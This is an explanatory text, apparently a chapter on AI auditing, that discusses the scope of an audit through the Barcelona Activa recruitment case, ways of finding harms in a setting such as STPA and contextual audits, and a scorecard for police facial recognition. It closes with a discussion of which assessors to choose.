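Others are more willing to rely on a system's outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, and says it works whatever is inside the system and produces evidence about the specific system under audit. In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a commercial auditor more bluntly dismissed the argument of Casper and colleagues as academics' commentary on a trade practised mostly in business.

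Much of this dispute is about how well an auditor can know a model. When the audit covers a whole decision process, the outside-the-box material matters most. With white-box access to a recruitment platform, an auditor could learn how it ranks candidates for a given search, but not which search the recruiter typed or which candidates they passed over. Diakopoulos argues more generally that access has to match the scope of the audit, and that auditors may need it from several organisations at once.

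What gets audited often depends on who is doing the audit. Nearly three-quarters of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed took an internal approach. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that, under the usual arrangement, internal teams have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and outside researchers, civil society groups and users see only outputs. An outside group may therefore audit a product because that is all it can reach. This is acceptable as long as the group doesn't present the result as a finding about the whole decision process.

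Developers also worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through an interface on the developer's servers, or work on site in a secure room, under confidentiality terms like those financial auditors accept. A deployer's records raise another problem because they contain personal data about applicants.

### Seven stages at Barcelona Activa

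Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited this process in *Applied and Filtered*, using about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

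The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst runs the search on TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

The platform operates at the fourth and fifth stages, where its filters include sex and age. People make the decisions at the other stages, mostly without written criteria.

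### The disparate impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Galdón-Clavell's main measure is the disparate impact ratio:

disparate impact ratio = selection rate of the group in question / selection rate of the reference group.

The reference group is the one with the highest rate. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women's entries and 9.45% of men's. The ratio is 7.43 / 9.45 = 0.786, so a woman's entry was about 79% as likely as a man's to reach the shortlist.

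The usual warning level of 0.80 (the "four-fifths rule") comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a lower ratio indicates adverse impact, and the employer must then show that its selection procedure is job-related. Galdón-Clavell uses 0.80 as a warning level rather than a legal test because neither EU nor Spanish law sets such a threshold.

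The rule's official standing in the United States weakened in 2026. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the government's personnel office then removed them from its own rules, effective 31 July, with limited effect on private employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep checking for disparate impact, because liability for it would outlast the guidelines.

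The ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the mid-salary jobs, 92.57% of women's entries and 90.55% of men's did not reach the shortlist, which gives a ratio of 1.02 and suggests almost no gap. The same decisions show a gap that looks serious when the auditor compares the small shares that did reach the shortlist.

Ratios between groups' pass rates multiply from stage to stage. If women pass a search at 0.85 times the rate of men and then pass a review at 0.85 times the rate, each stage clears the 0.80 threshold, but the overall ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. An auditor who checks only single stages can miss this. Gaps can also offset each other. A ratio of 0.75 at one stage and 1.25 at the next gives 0.94 overall, so an auditor who checks only the final result can miss that the first stage fell below the threshold.

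### Equal overall, unequal in parts

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates in Barcelona and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dividing each sex's share of hires by its share of registrations gives 0.967 for women and 1.035 for men. Dividing the women's figure by the men's gives a ratio of 0.93, well above 0.80.

The shortlisting stage looks different once the entries are split by type of job or by age:

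| Entries compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Jobs from €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Jobs over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Galdón-Clavell gives 0.77 for the last row, slightly lower than the published rates imply, but both figures are below the warning level. Women did as well as men in part-time and low-paid work but worse in full-time and better-paid work.

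Women also tended to be matched with lower-paid vacancies. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for vacancies matched with women and €17,639 for those matched with men. The average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors, so their concentration in badly paid sectors can't fully explain the gap. In real estate and architecture, women's share fell from 27.0% of matched candidates to 14.6% of the shortlist, but in health care it rose by 4.9 percentage points.

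The audit's starkest finding is that the data contain nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's active labour force. Comparing selection rates could not have revealed this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate and so can't trigger the four-fifths rule. Galdón-Clavell noticed the absence by comparing the agency's candidates with the official labour force survey. Older people may not have registered, or employers and analysts may have screened them out. The absence could also result from how someone cleaned or cut the dataset, in which case the agency may have served older people who were missing from the audited data.

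Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the model's output would have reported the near-equal hiring shares and cleared the system. This isn't quite fair to model audits, because the hiring shares also reflect the choices of analysts and employers. A good test of the matching software itself might have found a problem, but nobody outside TalentClue could run one. The case does show that a single overall figure can hide large gaps, even when it comes from the end of the process. An auditor who examines the whole process still has to break the results down by stage and group.

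### Five years of change

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 points in 2022. An auditor with data from only one of those years would have reported either a serious problem or a small one, depending on the year. Galdón-Clavell found no record of a retrained model or a deliberate reform between the two years.

Shortlisting also became rarer for everyone, falling from about 18% of entries to about 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. When all rates halve, a gap measured in percentage points halves too, even if women's relative chances stay the same. That alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points, but it narrowed further because women's relative chances also improved. If men and women had roughly equal numbers of entries, women's shortlisting rate rose from about 69% of men's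 in 2017 to 87% in 2022. The cause of this improvement is unknown, and the data cover only the last months of 2017 and the first nine months of 2022.

This is a reason to choose the audit period as carefully as the stages, and to keep monitoring after the audit ends. The five-year averages in the table can also hide changes over time. The ratio of 0.758 for full-time jobs combines years when the gap was wide with years when it was narrow, so it may not describe the agency as it was in 2022.

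### How far to trust the Barcelona figures

The dataset doesn't include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified men and women. It does record education, which may explain part of the gap. Analysts shortlisted candidates in most of the higher education categories at rates 40% to 42% below those of high school graduates, possibly because many of the jobs were entry-level. Women made up 58% to 62% of several of the more educated groups and only 37% of people with a secondary certificate. A preference against overqualified candidates would therefore have hurt women more, even if every analyst ignored sex. Most of the audit's comparisons split the data by one factor at a time, so the audit can't separate this effect from others.

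Some of the figures are also incomplete or hard to reconcile. Gender is missing from 24% of records and country of origin from 14.5%. If the 24% refers to all 497,000 entries, only about 378,000 have a gender, yet the paper gives more than 240,000 each for men and women. The missing share may refer to candidates rather than entries. The agency also did not systematically collect outcomes after sending a shortlist, so the 49.8% figure for women among those hired is less certain than it looks.

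The result for non-binary candidates rests on just 285 cases. Analysts shortlisted ten of them (3.51%), compared with 11.89% of men, a ratio of 0.295. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap that large, but a few more shortlisted people would have changed the ratio substantially. None of the 285 reached an employer, but one would expect only one or two to do so in a group of this size, since the agency forwarded only about 0.5% of entries even among Spanish candidates.

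Galdón-Clavell made dozens of comparisons and used a 5% significance level. In 20 sectors with no real differences, that level would produce about one false alarm on average. The gaps in mid-salary and full-time jobs are much better supported, with p-values below 0.001. But the tests treat entries as independent when one person may account for many of them, so even these p-values are probably too low.

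Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, the auditing firm whose method the audit used, and the paper recommends continuous evaluation, which such firms could sell. An EU research project funded the work, and its conditions limited the audit to bias and fairness. The audit therefore left out other harms, such as loss of privacy, although it covered all seven stages.

None of this removes the main gaps, but it does mean that they are gaps in outcomes and not proof that anyone discriminated. Galdón-Clavell says that the pool of candidates, the platform's filtering and the analysts' judgement could each have contributed, and that the data can't separate their effects.

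### What the agency could not learn from its vendor

TalentClue did not tell the agency or the auditor whether its search looked for exact words or similar meanings, how it weighted different parts of a profile, or whether the company had ever tested it for fairness. The matching and weighting could decide who appeared in the results. Spanish job titles often have masculine and feminine forms, and the agency could not rule out that the search required exact matches, in which case an analyst who typed *ingeniero* would miss a woman who had described herself as an *ingeniera*.

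But the vendor was responsible for only part of the missing information. The agency did not record which keywords its analysts chose, whether they filtered by sex or age, which profiles a search left out, or why an analyst rejected someone. So the auditor could not have reconstructed any past search, even if TalentClue had disclosed everything.

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) finds that employers using AI in hiring carry the legal responsibility for discrimination but usually get only a summary of how the software works. Vendors know the software but often can't see how employers set it up, and may have no reliable data on applicants' race or sex. A program that reads résumés, another that ranks them and an employer's cut-off score may each seem fair when tested alone but still discriminate when used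 together.

Large companies have this problem too. Davis and colleagues describe an ethics audit at the drug maker AstraZeneca, which depended on outside partners for models and training data. This limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

A deployer has the most leverage before it signs a contract. Galdón-Clavell wants public agencies to require access to documents, test results and operational data as a condition of purchase. Sharma and Molamohammadi also want vendors to state which definition of fairness their product aims for, because two components built to different definitions may not be fair when combined.

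### Time, cost and blame

Auditing the whole decision process has drawbacks. The Barcelona data end in September 2022 and the paper appeared in 2026, by which time the agency's practice may have changed again. The audit required obtaining five years of records, mapping the process and finding comparable labour statistics, yet the auditor could not say whether the software or the staff had caused the gaps. A manager might reasonably prefer a quick test of the software that at least points to something the vendor can fix.

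The review by Davis and colleagues gives this objection some support. The 58 documents it covers target 33 different qualities in total and seven each on average, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard. About two-thirds divide the auditing among several roles, often including the system's own developers. Davis and colleagues warn that the auditor can then in effect become the party under audit. A wide audit can examine everything superficially and leave nobody responsible for its conclusion.

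A narrow audit doesn't settle who is at fault either. If a test finds nothing wrong with the matching software, the vendor can show a certificate, but women are still missing from the shortlist. If the test does find a fault, it may explain only a small part of why they are missing.

Much of the vagueness in Barcelona came from missing records, not from the boundary. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, and that poor logging makes audits harder. Sharma and Molamohammadi list what a hiring system should log for each decision: the software version, the settings and cut-offs, and any manual override. With this log, an auditor could rerun old searches with one thing changed, such as a keyword or an age filter, and see who is added to or dropped from the results. They could also compare the profiles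 the platform returned with the ones the analyst chose, which would separate the platform's effect from the analyst's.

An auditor can also keep costs down by mapping the whole process but testing only parts of it. Galdón-Clavell began by listing the risks at each of the seven stages and what the agency could see there, which takes interviews and documents but little computation. That step alone would have revealed that analysts could filter by sex and age without leaving a trace. The auditor can then run the expensive tests at the stages where a gap first appears or where a mistake would do the most harm. Sharma and Molamohammadi ask for more, including audits at least every quarter, which a small employer could hardly afford.

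Sometimes a narrow audit is the right one. A developer choosing between two versions of a matching model needs to compare the models, and a vendor with hundreds of customers should not leave each of them to find the same defect. The researchers who audited pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, examined only one product because they could not get access to the company's other tools. They stated that limit, so readers can tell what the result covers.

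Identifying the cause of a problem may still not lead to a repair, because a vendor can't change how an employer sets its cut-offs and the employer can't rewrite the vendor's ranking. Sharma and Molamohammadi therefore want the contract to specify, before anyone has found a problem, who fixes which kind, by when and at whose expense.

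## Finding the possible harms in a setting before testing

Once an auditor has decided how much of a system to examine, they still have to decide what to look for, because a test measures only the harms that someone has thought of. Suppose a city housing office uses AI software to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency. The developer reports that the software agrees with experienced clerks on 95% of past requests. An auditor could repeat that test and still not know whether tenants get dangerous faults repaired in time. To find better questions, the auditor can work through seven steps:

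1. State the purpose and the alternative without AI. The office wants to repair dangerous faults sooner. It could instead hire another clerk, or give clerks a simple rule such as gas leaks and broken heating first.
2. List the users and the affected people. Clerks use the software, while tenants, their neighbours and the repair crews live with the results.
3. Observe how people do the work. Many older tenants phone instead of writing, and a clerk types a one-line summary of the call.
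4. Write down the assumptions built into the system. The software assumes that a serious fault comes with a description that sounds serious.
5. Trace how each assumption could lead to harm. A clerk types "damp in bedroom", the software ranks the request low, and a child with asthma sleeps in that room for two months.
6. Rank the harms by how severe, likely and widespread they are, and by whether anyone could undo them.
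7. Turn the worst ones into questions a test can answer. When tenants report the same fault by phone and in writing, does the phoned request get a lower rank, and how often does a clerk correct it within a day?

The way clerks sorted requests before the software gives the test a baseline. If they also put short requests at the bottom of the pile, the software may have changed nothing, and the office would gain more from taking better notes on the phone.

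Ranking the harms is the least certain step. Safety engineers often combine the severity of a harm with its probability, but before testing, an auditor can usually only guess the probability. Multiplying that guess by a severity score makes it look more precise than it is. It is often better to test a severe harm of unknown probability before a well-known mild one. The auditor should also write down which harms they decided not to test and why, or readers will assume nobody thought of them.

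### Field observation and interviews

To learn how staff use a system in practice, an observer sits with them at busy and quiet times and asks them to explain cases as they handle them. Manuals describe how staff should use the system, and managers often repeat the manual. The observer notes what staff check outside the software and what they do when it gives an odd result. In separate interviews, without a manager present, staff may describe shortcuts they would hide while being watched. Questions about the last time the software got something wrong tend to get more specific answers than general questions do.

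*Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "contextual audit" for an audit that starts by finding the possible harms in a setting. The auditor picks one specific use of a system and examines its outputs within the practices that produce them. They also read the documentation and research behind the system, because its users may take decades-old design decisions for granted. Harvey and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that audits of a child-welfare tool overstated racial bias because caseworkers followed the tool selectively and removed some of the disparity.

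Fieldwork is slow, and people may work more carefully when someone is watching. It also covers few sites, and an auditor who spends a week in one housing office may learn little about another that takes all its requests through an app.

### Assumed bodies in motion capture

Motion-capture systems use sensors such as cameras to infer the position and movement of a person's skeleton. Game makers use them to animate characters, and other organisations use them in physical therapy, to monitor safety at work or to recognise people by their walk. Harvey and colleagues audited a system at New York University run by staff who work with artists, museums and companies. Its 24 infrared cameras track markers on a tight suit, and software infers the wearer's skeleton from the markers.

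Harvey and colleagues want auditors to establish, before testing a system, what it captures and infers, how it turns that into data, how people decided which measurements count as true, what those measurements assume, and how the assumptions could cause harm in this particular use. In the summer of 2023, they spent a day shadowing the staff and learning to operate the system. They then returned for two separate weeks of measurements and interviewed the staff informally.

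The staff carefully calibrated the cameras and placed the markers, then trusted the measurements unless something looked "wonky", such as a stretched neck or a twisted limb. They did not check the results against another instrument.

The documentation and an earlier review of motion-capture research by some of the same researchers showed which bodies the software might get wrong, something observation alone did not reveal. The first scientists to measure body segments dismembered corpses or put pins into living people's bones, and modern systems rely largely on data from a small number of thin male cadavers. The software assumes that everyone has the same body landmarks and a standard amount of soft tissue between marker and bone. In early research on how moving skin and fat shift the markers, only 5% of the subjects were recorded as overweight.

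These findings matter more together because a skeleton that is slightly wrong for a larger person may still look normal on the screen, and staff who check by eye will not notice the error. In a video game, the error might produce a character that misrepresents someone's body. The consequences can be more serious when others reuse the technology for another purpose. Microsoft's Kinect, for example, was a game controller that soon became a basis for home rehabilitation systems.

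Harvey and colleagues therefore decided to test whether measurements held up across body size, sex and time. They included time because calibration and marker placement vary between sessions. They also needed a comparison for the software, but nobody agrees on the true length of a body part such as a forearm, because the bones are out of reach and the distance between points on the skin changes with posture. They chose a tape measure but did not treat it as correct, since using one also relies on landmarks being equally easy to find on every body. Instead, they followed the principle of symmetry from the sociology of science, which means examining rival claims in the same way, as if either could be true. When tape and software disagreed, they asked what could have gone wrong with each.

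They measured 24 people with both methods, and 12 of them came back about a month later. The gap between tape and software measurements did not vary significantly with sex or between sessions, but it did vary with body size for two measurements. The gap in shoulder width was larger for people with narrower shoulders, and the gap in standing height was larger for taller people. At a given height, the gap also grew with body mass index (BMI), a ratio of weight to height. Weight had the opposite effect when added to the statistical model, which is hard to interpret because height and BMI together determine weight.

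The researchers call these results exploratory, with good reason. They counted a measurement as reliable if they found no statistically significant variation, but with only 11 men and 13 women, they could have missed any difference between the sexes that wasn't large. Most participants had a BMI in the normal range, so the test included few of the people identified in the preparatory work. The researchers also placed the markers themselves, less skillfully than the studio's staff would have, which may have caused some of the error. The preparation gave them a much better question than "is it accurate?", but they would need more participants, especially people with higher BMIs, to answer it.

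### Hazard analysis

Engineers who study accidents in aviation or chemical plants have long known that a system can fail even when every part works. Rismani and colleagues apply these engineers' vocabulary to AI. An attribute is an observable property of a system, and a criterion is the limit that separates its safe values from unsafe ones. Crossing that limit creates a hazard. For a lending model, the attribute could be how approvals are distributed between groups, and the criterion could be equal approval rates. A large gap in those rates would be the hazard, and the harm would occur when people could not get loans.

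Suppose the housing office's software ranks every request correctly. A duplicate filter deletes the older of two requests about the same fault, so crews see the latest details. Within each level of urgency, a scheduler sends crews to the oldest request first. A tenant with a leaking ceiling writes every week to ask when someone is coming. Each message replaces the previous one and sends the tenant to the back of the queue.

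All three parts meet their specifications, so tests of each part would find nothing wrong. One method for finding such problems is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, including the feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask what would happen in four cases:

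- Nobody takes the action when it is needed.
- Someone takes it when it is unsafe.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, they work out how each unsafe case could come about. Here the unsafe case is sending a crew too late. The analyst would ask how the scheduler determines the age of a request and find that it uses the date of the latest message. The analyst could then test whether tenants who write several times wait longer than tenants who write once about a similar fault.

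An engineer using STPA will find problems only in the parts of the setting that the diagram includes. If it shows only the software, the engineer will miss a problem in how clerks answer the phone, which is one reason to do the fieldwork first. STPA also suits some harms better than others. It is much easier to say which action would prevent a flooded flat than which would stop tenants from feeling that the office treats them as a nuisance.

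### Impact assessment with affected people

In a structured impact assessment, which some laws require, an organisation answers set questions on a form. It can do this without talking to anyone outside, but tenants could tell the office things that neither its staff nor an engineer would know, such as who is afraid to complain because their lease is about to end.

The organiser should describe a concrete use in plain words, including what happens after a mistake, and ask participants to talk through how that use would affect them. This should come before they see a list of known harms, because the list may narrow the discussion. The organiser then adds the known harms, asks which harms participants would find hardest to bear, and records disagreements. Later, the organiser tells participants what changed as a result.

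*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) includes a card on live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a police watchlist. The card lists the declared aims, such as finding wanted people, and possible harms. One possible harm is that the technology can burden marginalised communities more because of where the police use it, even if it is equally accurate for everyone. A test of the software could not detect this, so an auditor would need a record of where the cameras stood, how long they were there, and who lives in those areas.

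A form can also distort what people report. Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, cite an argument by Metcalf and colleagues that the "impacts" in such assessments often stand in for the harms people actually experience. For example, days of delay may be a fair measure of inconvenience but capture poorly what it is like to live with a leaking ceiling. Rakova and Dobbe want assessments to accept a wider range of evidence, start from a particular place and give people a way to obtain redress.

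They also describe research on forest management in Nepal, where people's knowledge of the forest differed with gender, literacy and caste, so one community representative could not have supplied all of it.

### The audit of police facial recognition

Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, took a different approach and turned existing standards into a scorecard for one technology in one jurisdiction, police facial recognition in England and Wales. They drew on legislation, court rulings, official guidance and feedback from more than 30 people in universities, government, civil society and policing. At its launch, recorded in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022), Radiya-Dixit described four groups of questions:

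| Part of the scorecard | What it covers | A failing the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | Human rights, data protection and equality law | South Wales Police used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest |
| Reliability | Accuracy, bias and sound practice | The Metropolitan Police did not publish its evaluation of racial and gender bias |
| Police decisions | How officers review matches, their training, and what happens when someone suffers harm | The forces had no clear means of redress |
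| Expertise and oversight | Ethics committees, civil society and the wider community | The ethics body for the South Wales trials had no independent experts in human rights or data protection |

The researchers applied the scorecard to three deployments, and all three failed. The first was a trial of live facial recognition by South Wales Police from 2017 to 2019, which the Court of Appeal had already ruled unlawful. Its watchlist included people who had been arrested but not convicted. The second was the Metropolitan Police's live trial in London from 2016 to 2019. The force released no demographic data on the resulting arrests, so outsiders could not check for racial profiling. In the third, from December 2021 to March 2022, South Wales Police officers photographed people they had stopped and used a phone app to compare the photos with a watchlist. This avoided scanning whole crowds, but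 the force had not consulted the public or civil society before its trials.

A police trial can fail the scorecard without breaking the law. Neff told Tech Monitor that the standards were a benchmark, and the Met replied that the courts had recognised a legal basis for its use of the technology. The researchers went further than their findings required when they backed calls for a ban on police facial recognition in public spaces. The failures are a good reason to stop the three trials, but the case for a general ban also depends on whether the police could meet the standards in future.

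The speakers at the launch disagreed about this. Fraser Sampson, then the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, argued that at least one use had to be able to pass, or the scorecard would be a list of unattainable ideals. Nour Haider of the campaign group Privacy International thought the length of the list was a reason for police to keep to restricted uses, such as comparing one face with one record inside a police station. Radiya-Dixit thought a use could pass in principle but doubted that current ones came close.

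If every deployment fails, the overall verdict does not help anyone choose between them. The individual answers are more useful because they show which failures could be fixed soon and which may take longer. A police force can publish its bias tests within weeks, while deciding who may lawfully appear on a watchlist may take an Act of Parliament.

### Police use since the audit

The National Physical Laboratory later tested the software used by both forces. The Minderoo Centre's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) welcomed a substantial improvement in accuracy. But the Met's earlier trials had used a match threshold at which the software would have worked worse for Black people, and this came to light only after the police had used the software on real crowds. In the 2026 deliberation card, the Met claims only that "there are settings" at which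 differences between groups are not statistically significant. An auditor who knew beforehand that these differences depend on the threshold would ask which threshold officers use and who can change it.

In August 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published an audit of South Wales and Gwent police. Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* reports that the regulator found "a high level of assurance" in their procedures. South Wales Police therefore failed one audit and did well in another. Its practices may have improved between the two, but the auditors also looked for different things. The ICO concentrated on data protection rather than the technology itself, while the scorecard also covers bias in the software and consultation with the public.

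Police use has meanwhile grown. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, a government guide, every force in England and Wales now searches for suspects in recorded images, thousands of times a month. In London, the Met ran a six-month pilot with fixed live cameras in Croydon. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. These figures do not show how many people officers stopped by mistake. In June 2026, the Met announced that it would put cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that policing would fail if it was not allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals. *Liberty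 slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reports that Liberty, a human rights group, wanted the Met to pause until Parliament had passed a law.

On 4 November, the government promised such a law, with an independent watchdog, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Later that month, Privacy International (2026) reported that the Met had begun a six-month trial giving 100 officers facial recognition on their phones. The phone trial in South Wales had failed the scorecard four years earlier, so the Met already had a list of problems to fix before it started.

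### The power test

In a contextual audit, auditors can examine a system's assumptions closely without asking whether anyone should use the system. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a four-question "power test" to address this omission.

| Question | What the auditor would add | How it could change an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Who chose the objective and the proxies, what else they considered, and what would happen without automation | A hospital has to justify using cost to represent medical need |
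| Who controls the system? | Who owns the data, model and computing, and whether the buyer can inspect, replace or switch off the system | A job agency asks for search logs and independent tests before it signs the contract |
| Who gains, and who bears the errors? | Costs that the system shifts to other people, such as delays, paperwork and appeals | The hours tenants spend chasing repairs count against the office's savings |
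| Who can contest a decision? | Whether people can get information, correct their data, reach a responsible official and receive a timely remedy | The auditor follows real complaints from people stopped in error and times the replies |

Ragnedda and Ruiu worry about "bias laundering". Someone makes a political choice about what a system should predict, developers turn that choice into a technical target, and auditors check that the system meets the target. The choice then reaches the public with the authority of an audit, although nobody has examined the choice itself. An auditor who asks the first question must at least name who made the choice.

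A city might object that nobody elected the auditor to decide how to ration repairs. The auditor can respect that by leaving the decision to the council and recording who made it, on what grounds, and whether tenants had a say. Ragnedda and Ruiu do want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before deployment, but arranging that is more the council's responsibility than the auditor's.

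The power test is a proposal from an opinion article and has no pass mark, so an organisation could answer all four questions and change nothing. The test would have more effect if the organisation agreed in advance not to buy a system under certain conditions, such as when the contract gives no access to logs or when no official has the power to grant an appeal. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest building the questions into existing impact assessments and procurement reviews, where such conditions would fit easily.

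### How auditors miss harms

Checklists save time, but they reflect the concerns of the place where they were written. Radiya-Dixit said that anyone using the police scorecard elsewhere would have to adapt it to local law and to the structure and history of policing there. In India, for example, religion or caste might matter more than some of the categories in the British version. An auditor there who copied the British list could complete every item without asking about caste. It is safer to do the fieldwork first and then use a checklist to look for gaps.

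Auditors may also choose harms because they are easy to measure. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles and found that about 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Few covered dignity, responsibility or sustainability. They note that evaluators often choose measures for convenience, by precedent or because a tool is available. In the housing office, comparing average ranks by postcode would be easier than finding out whether tenants had given up reporting faults. Auditors can guard against this by ranking the harms before looking at the available tests. If a serious harm has no good measure, interviews or a review of individual cases may still provide evidence.

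Sometimes the client does not let the auditor examine the system's purpose. A contract may cover whether the software ranks repair requests consistently but exclude whether the office has enough repair crews. The auditor may have to accept that limit, but should state it in the findings next to the result, so that the office cannot present a consistent ranking as proof that tenants get their repairs.

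Even careful preparation will miss some harms. People find new uses for a system, a supplier changes a model, or, as Haider feared, a police force abroad buys a technology that had safeguards in its home country. The housing office could reserve part of the testing budget for problems nobody predicted, repeat the analysis whenever it changes the software, and give tenants an easy way to report trouble. Someone must also be able to act on those reports. Sampson said that an ethics committee needs a "so-what capability", meaning the power to intervene and, if necessary, halt a system until there is more evidence.

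## Choosing who assesses

In the housing office, a tenant who phones about a fault knows that the clerk reduces a five-minute call to a one-line note. A statistician knows how many calls an audit would need to examine to show that this delays repairs. The manager can get the call records, and a journalist can make the council answer for them. Hardly anyone has all these advantages, so an auditor choosing colleagues has to decide which ones the team can do without.

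| Assessor | Knowledge of the setting | Technical skill | Independence | Access | Power to make findings count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Good on the product, often weak on its use | High | Low | High | Can repair faults if managers agree |
| Hired firm | Depends on the contract | High | Limited by the fee | What the client allows | Advice the client can ignore |
| Independent researchers | Depends on fieldwork | High | High | Usually low | Publication, often slow |
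| Regulator | Broad but seldom local | Uneven | High, except over the state's own systems | High where the law grants it | Orders and fines |
| Journalists | Good if sources talk | Uneven | High | Low, apart from leaks | Public pressure |
| Domain professionals | High for their service | Usually low | Depends on their employer | Records they use at work | Professional standing |
| Front-line staff | High for daily practice | Usually low | Low, with a job at stake | Individual cases | Can override or report |
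| Users | High for their own use | Usually low | High | Outputs only | Complaints, or leaving |
| Affected people | High for the consequences | Usually low | High, but with a stake in the result | Often none | Complaints, courts and votes |

The rows describe typical cases, and some people fit more than one. A nurse may use a system at work and later be a patient whose care depends on it.

Assessors also differ in when they can start. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, place audits by researchers, journalists and affected communities after deployment, while a developer's own team can start before it. Outsiders therefore tend to find a harm only after somebody has suffered it.

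### Who audits now

*Who Audits the Auditors?* found 438 individuals and 189 organisations that audited AI or did closely related work. Its survey went to contacts at all 189 organisations and received 152 responses, but only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit themselves. The study also included ten interviews.

About 78% of the auditors checked accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness, but only about half checked whether people had a good way to report harm or appeal. Of the 46 who answered a question about involving those most at risk, 19 (41%) called it critical. Only two of those 19 linked to documents showing that they had done so, though the others may have done so too, since many auditors cannot share their clients' documents.

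In the scan, access also varied with the auditor's position. No internal auditor lacked necessary data or technical access, but 58% of hired auditors and 50% of outsiders did. However, half of the outsiders always disclosed their results, while 30% of internal and hired auditors could disclose theirs at most half the time. These percentages come from very small groups (12 internal auditors, 16 hired and 11 outside), so one person's answer can change them by several points.

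Good access did not guarantee that anyone acted on the findings. About 65% of auditors had no commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the organisation did not make.

These figures are a baseline from 2022, mostly for the United States, where 90 of the responses came from. One auditor each came from Africa, Asia and South America. The researchers looked for professional auditors and did not systematically include community groups that do similar work. They also did not ask about auditors' demographic backgrounds, so the scan cannot show how diverse the profession was.

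Davis and colleagues found in their newer review that insiders did most of the auditing. Their figures are based on documents and the scan's are based on people, so comparing the two can't show a trend. The clearest change since 2022 is that AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises.

### The argument for diverse assessors

People who want a wider range of assessors usually make two claims at once:

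1. People notice a harm when they are in a position to see it.
2. Engineers on the same team see a system from similar positions, so they tend to miss the same harms.
3. A team with people in different positions will therefore find more of the harms.
4. People who bear a risk also have a claim to help judge whether it is acceptable.
5. They should therefore have a say in the audit as well as supplying information to it.

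The claim about knowledge ends at the third step, and the last two steps are about legitimacy. Tenants could have a right to a say even if they told the auditor nothing new, and they could be the best source of information without having any right to decide.

### Do different people find different harms?

Suppose an engineer has a 5% chance of thinking of a particular harm and a tenant has a 40% chance. If everyone works independently, the chance that at least one person thinks of it is 40% with ten engineers (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% with two tenants (1 − 0.6²). If the engineers share training and tools, their guesses are not independent, so the tenth engineer adds even less. For a data leak, an engineer would probably be more likely than a tenant to think of the harm.

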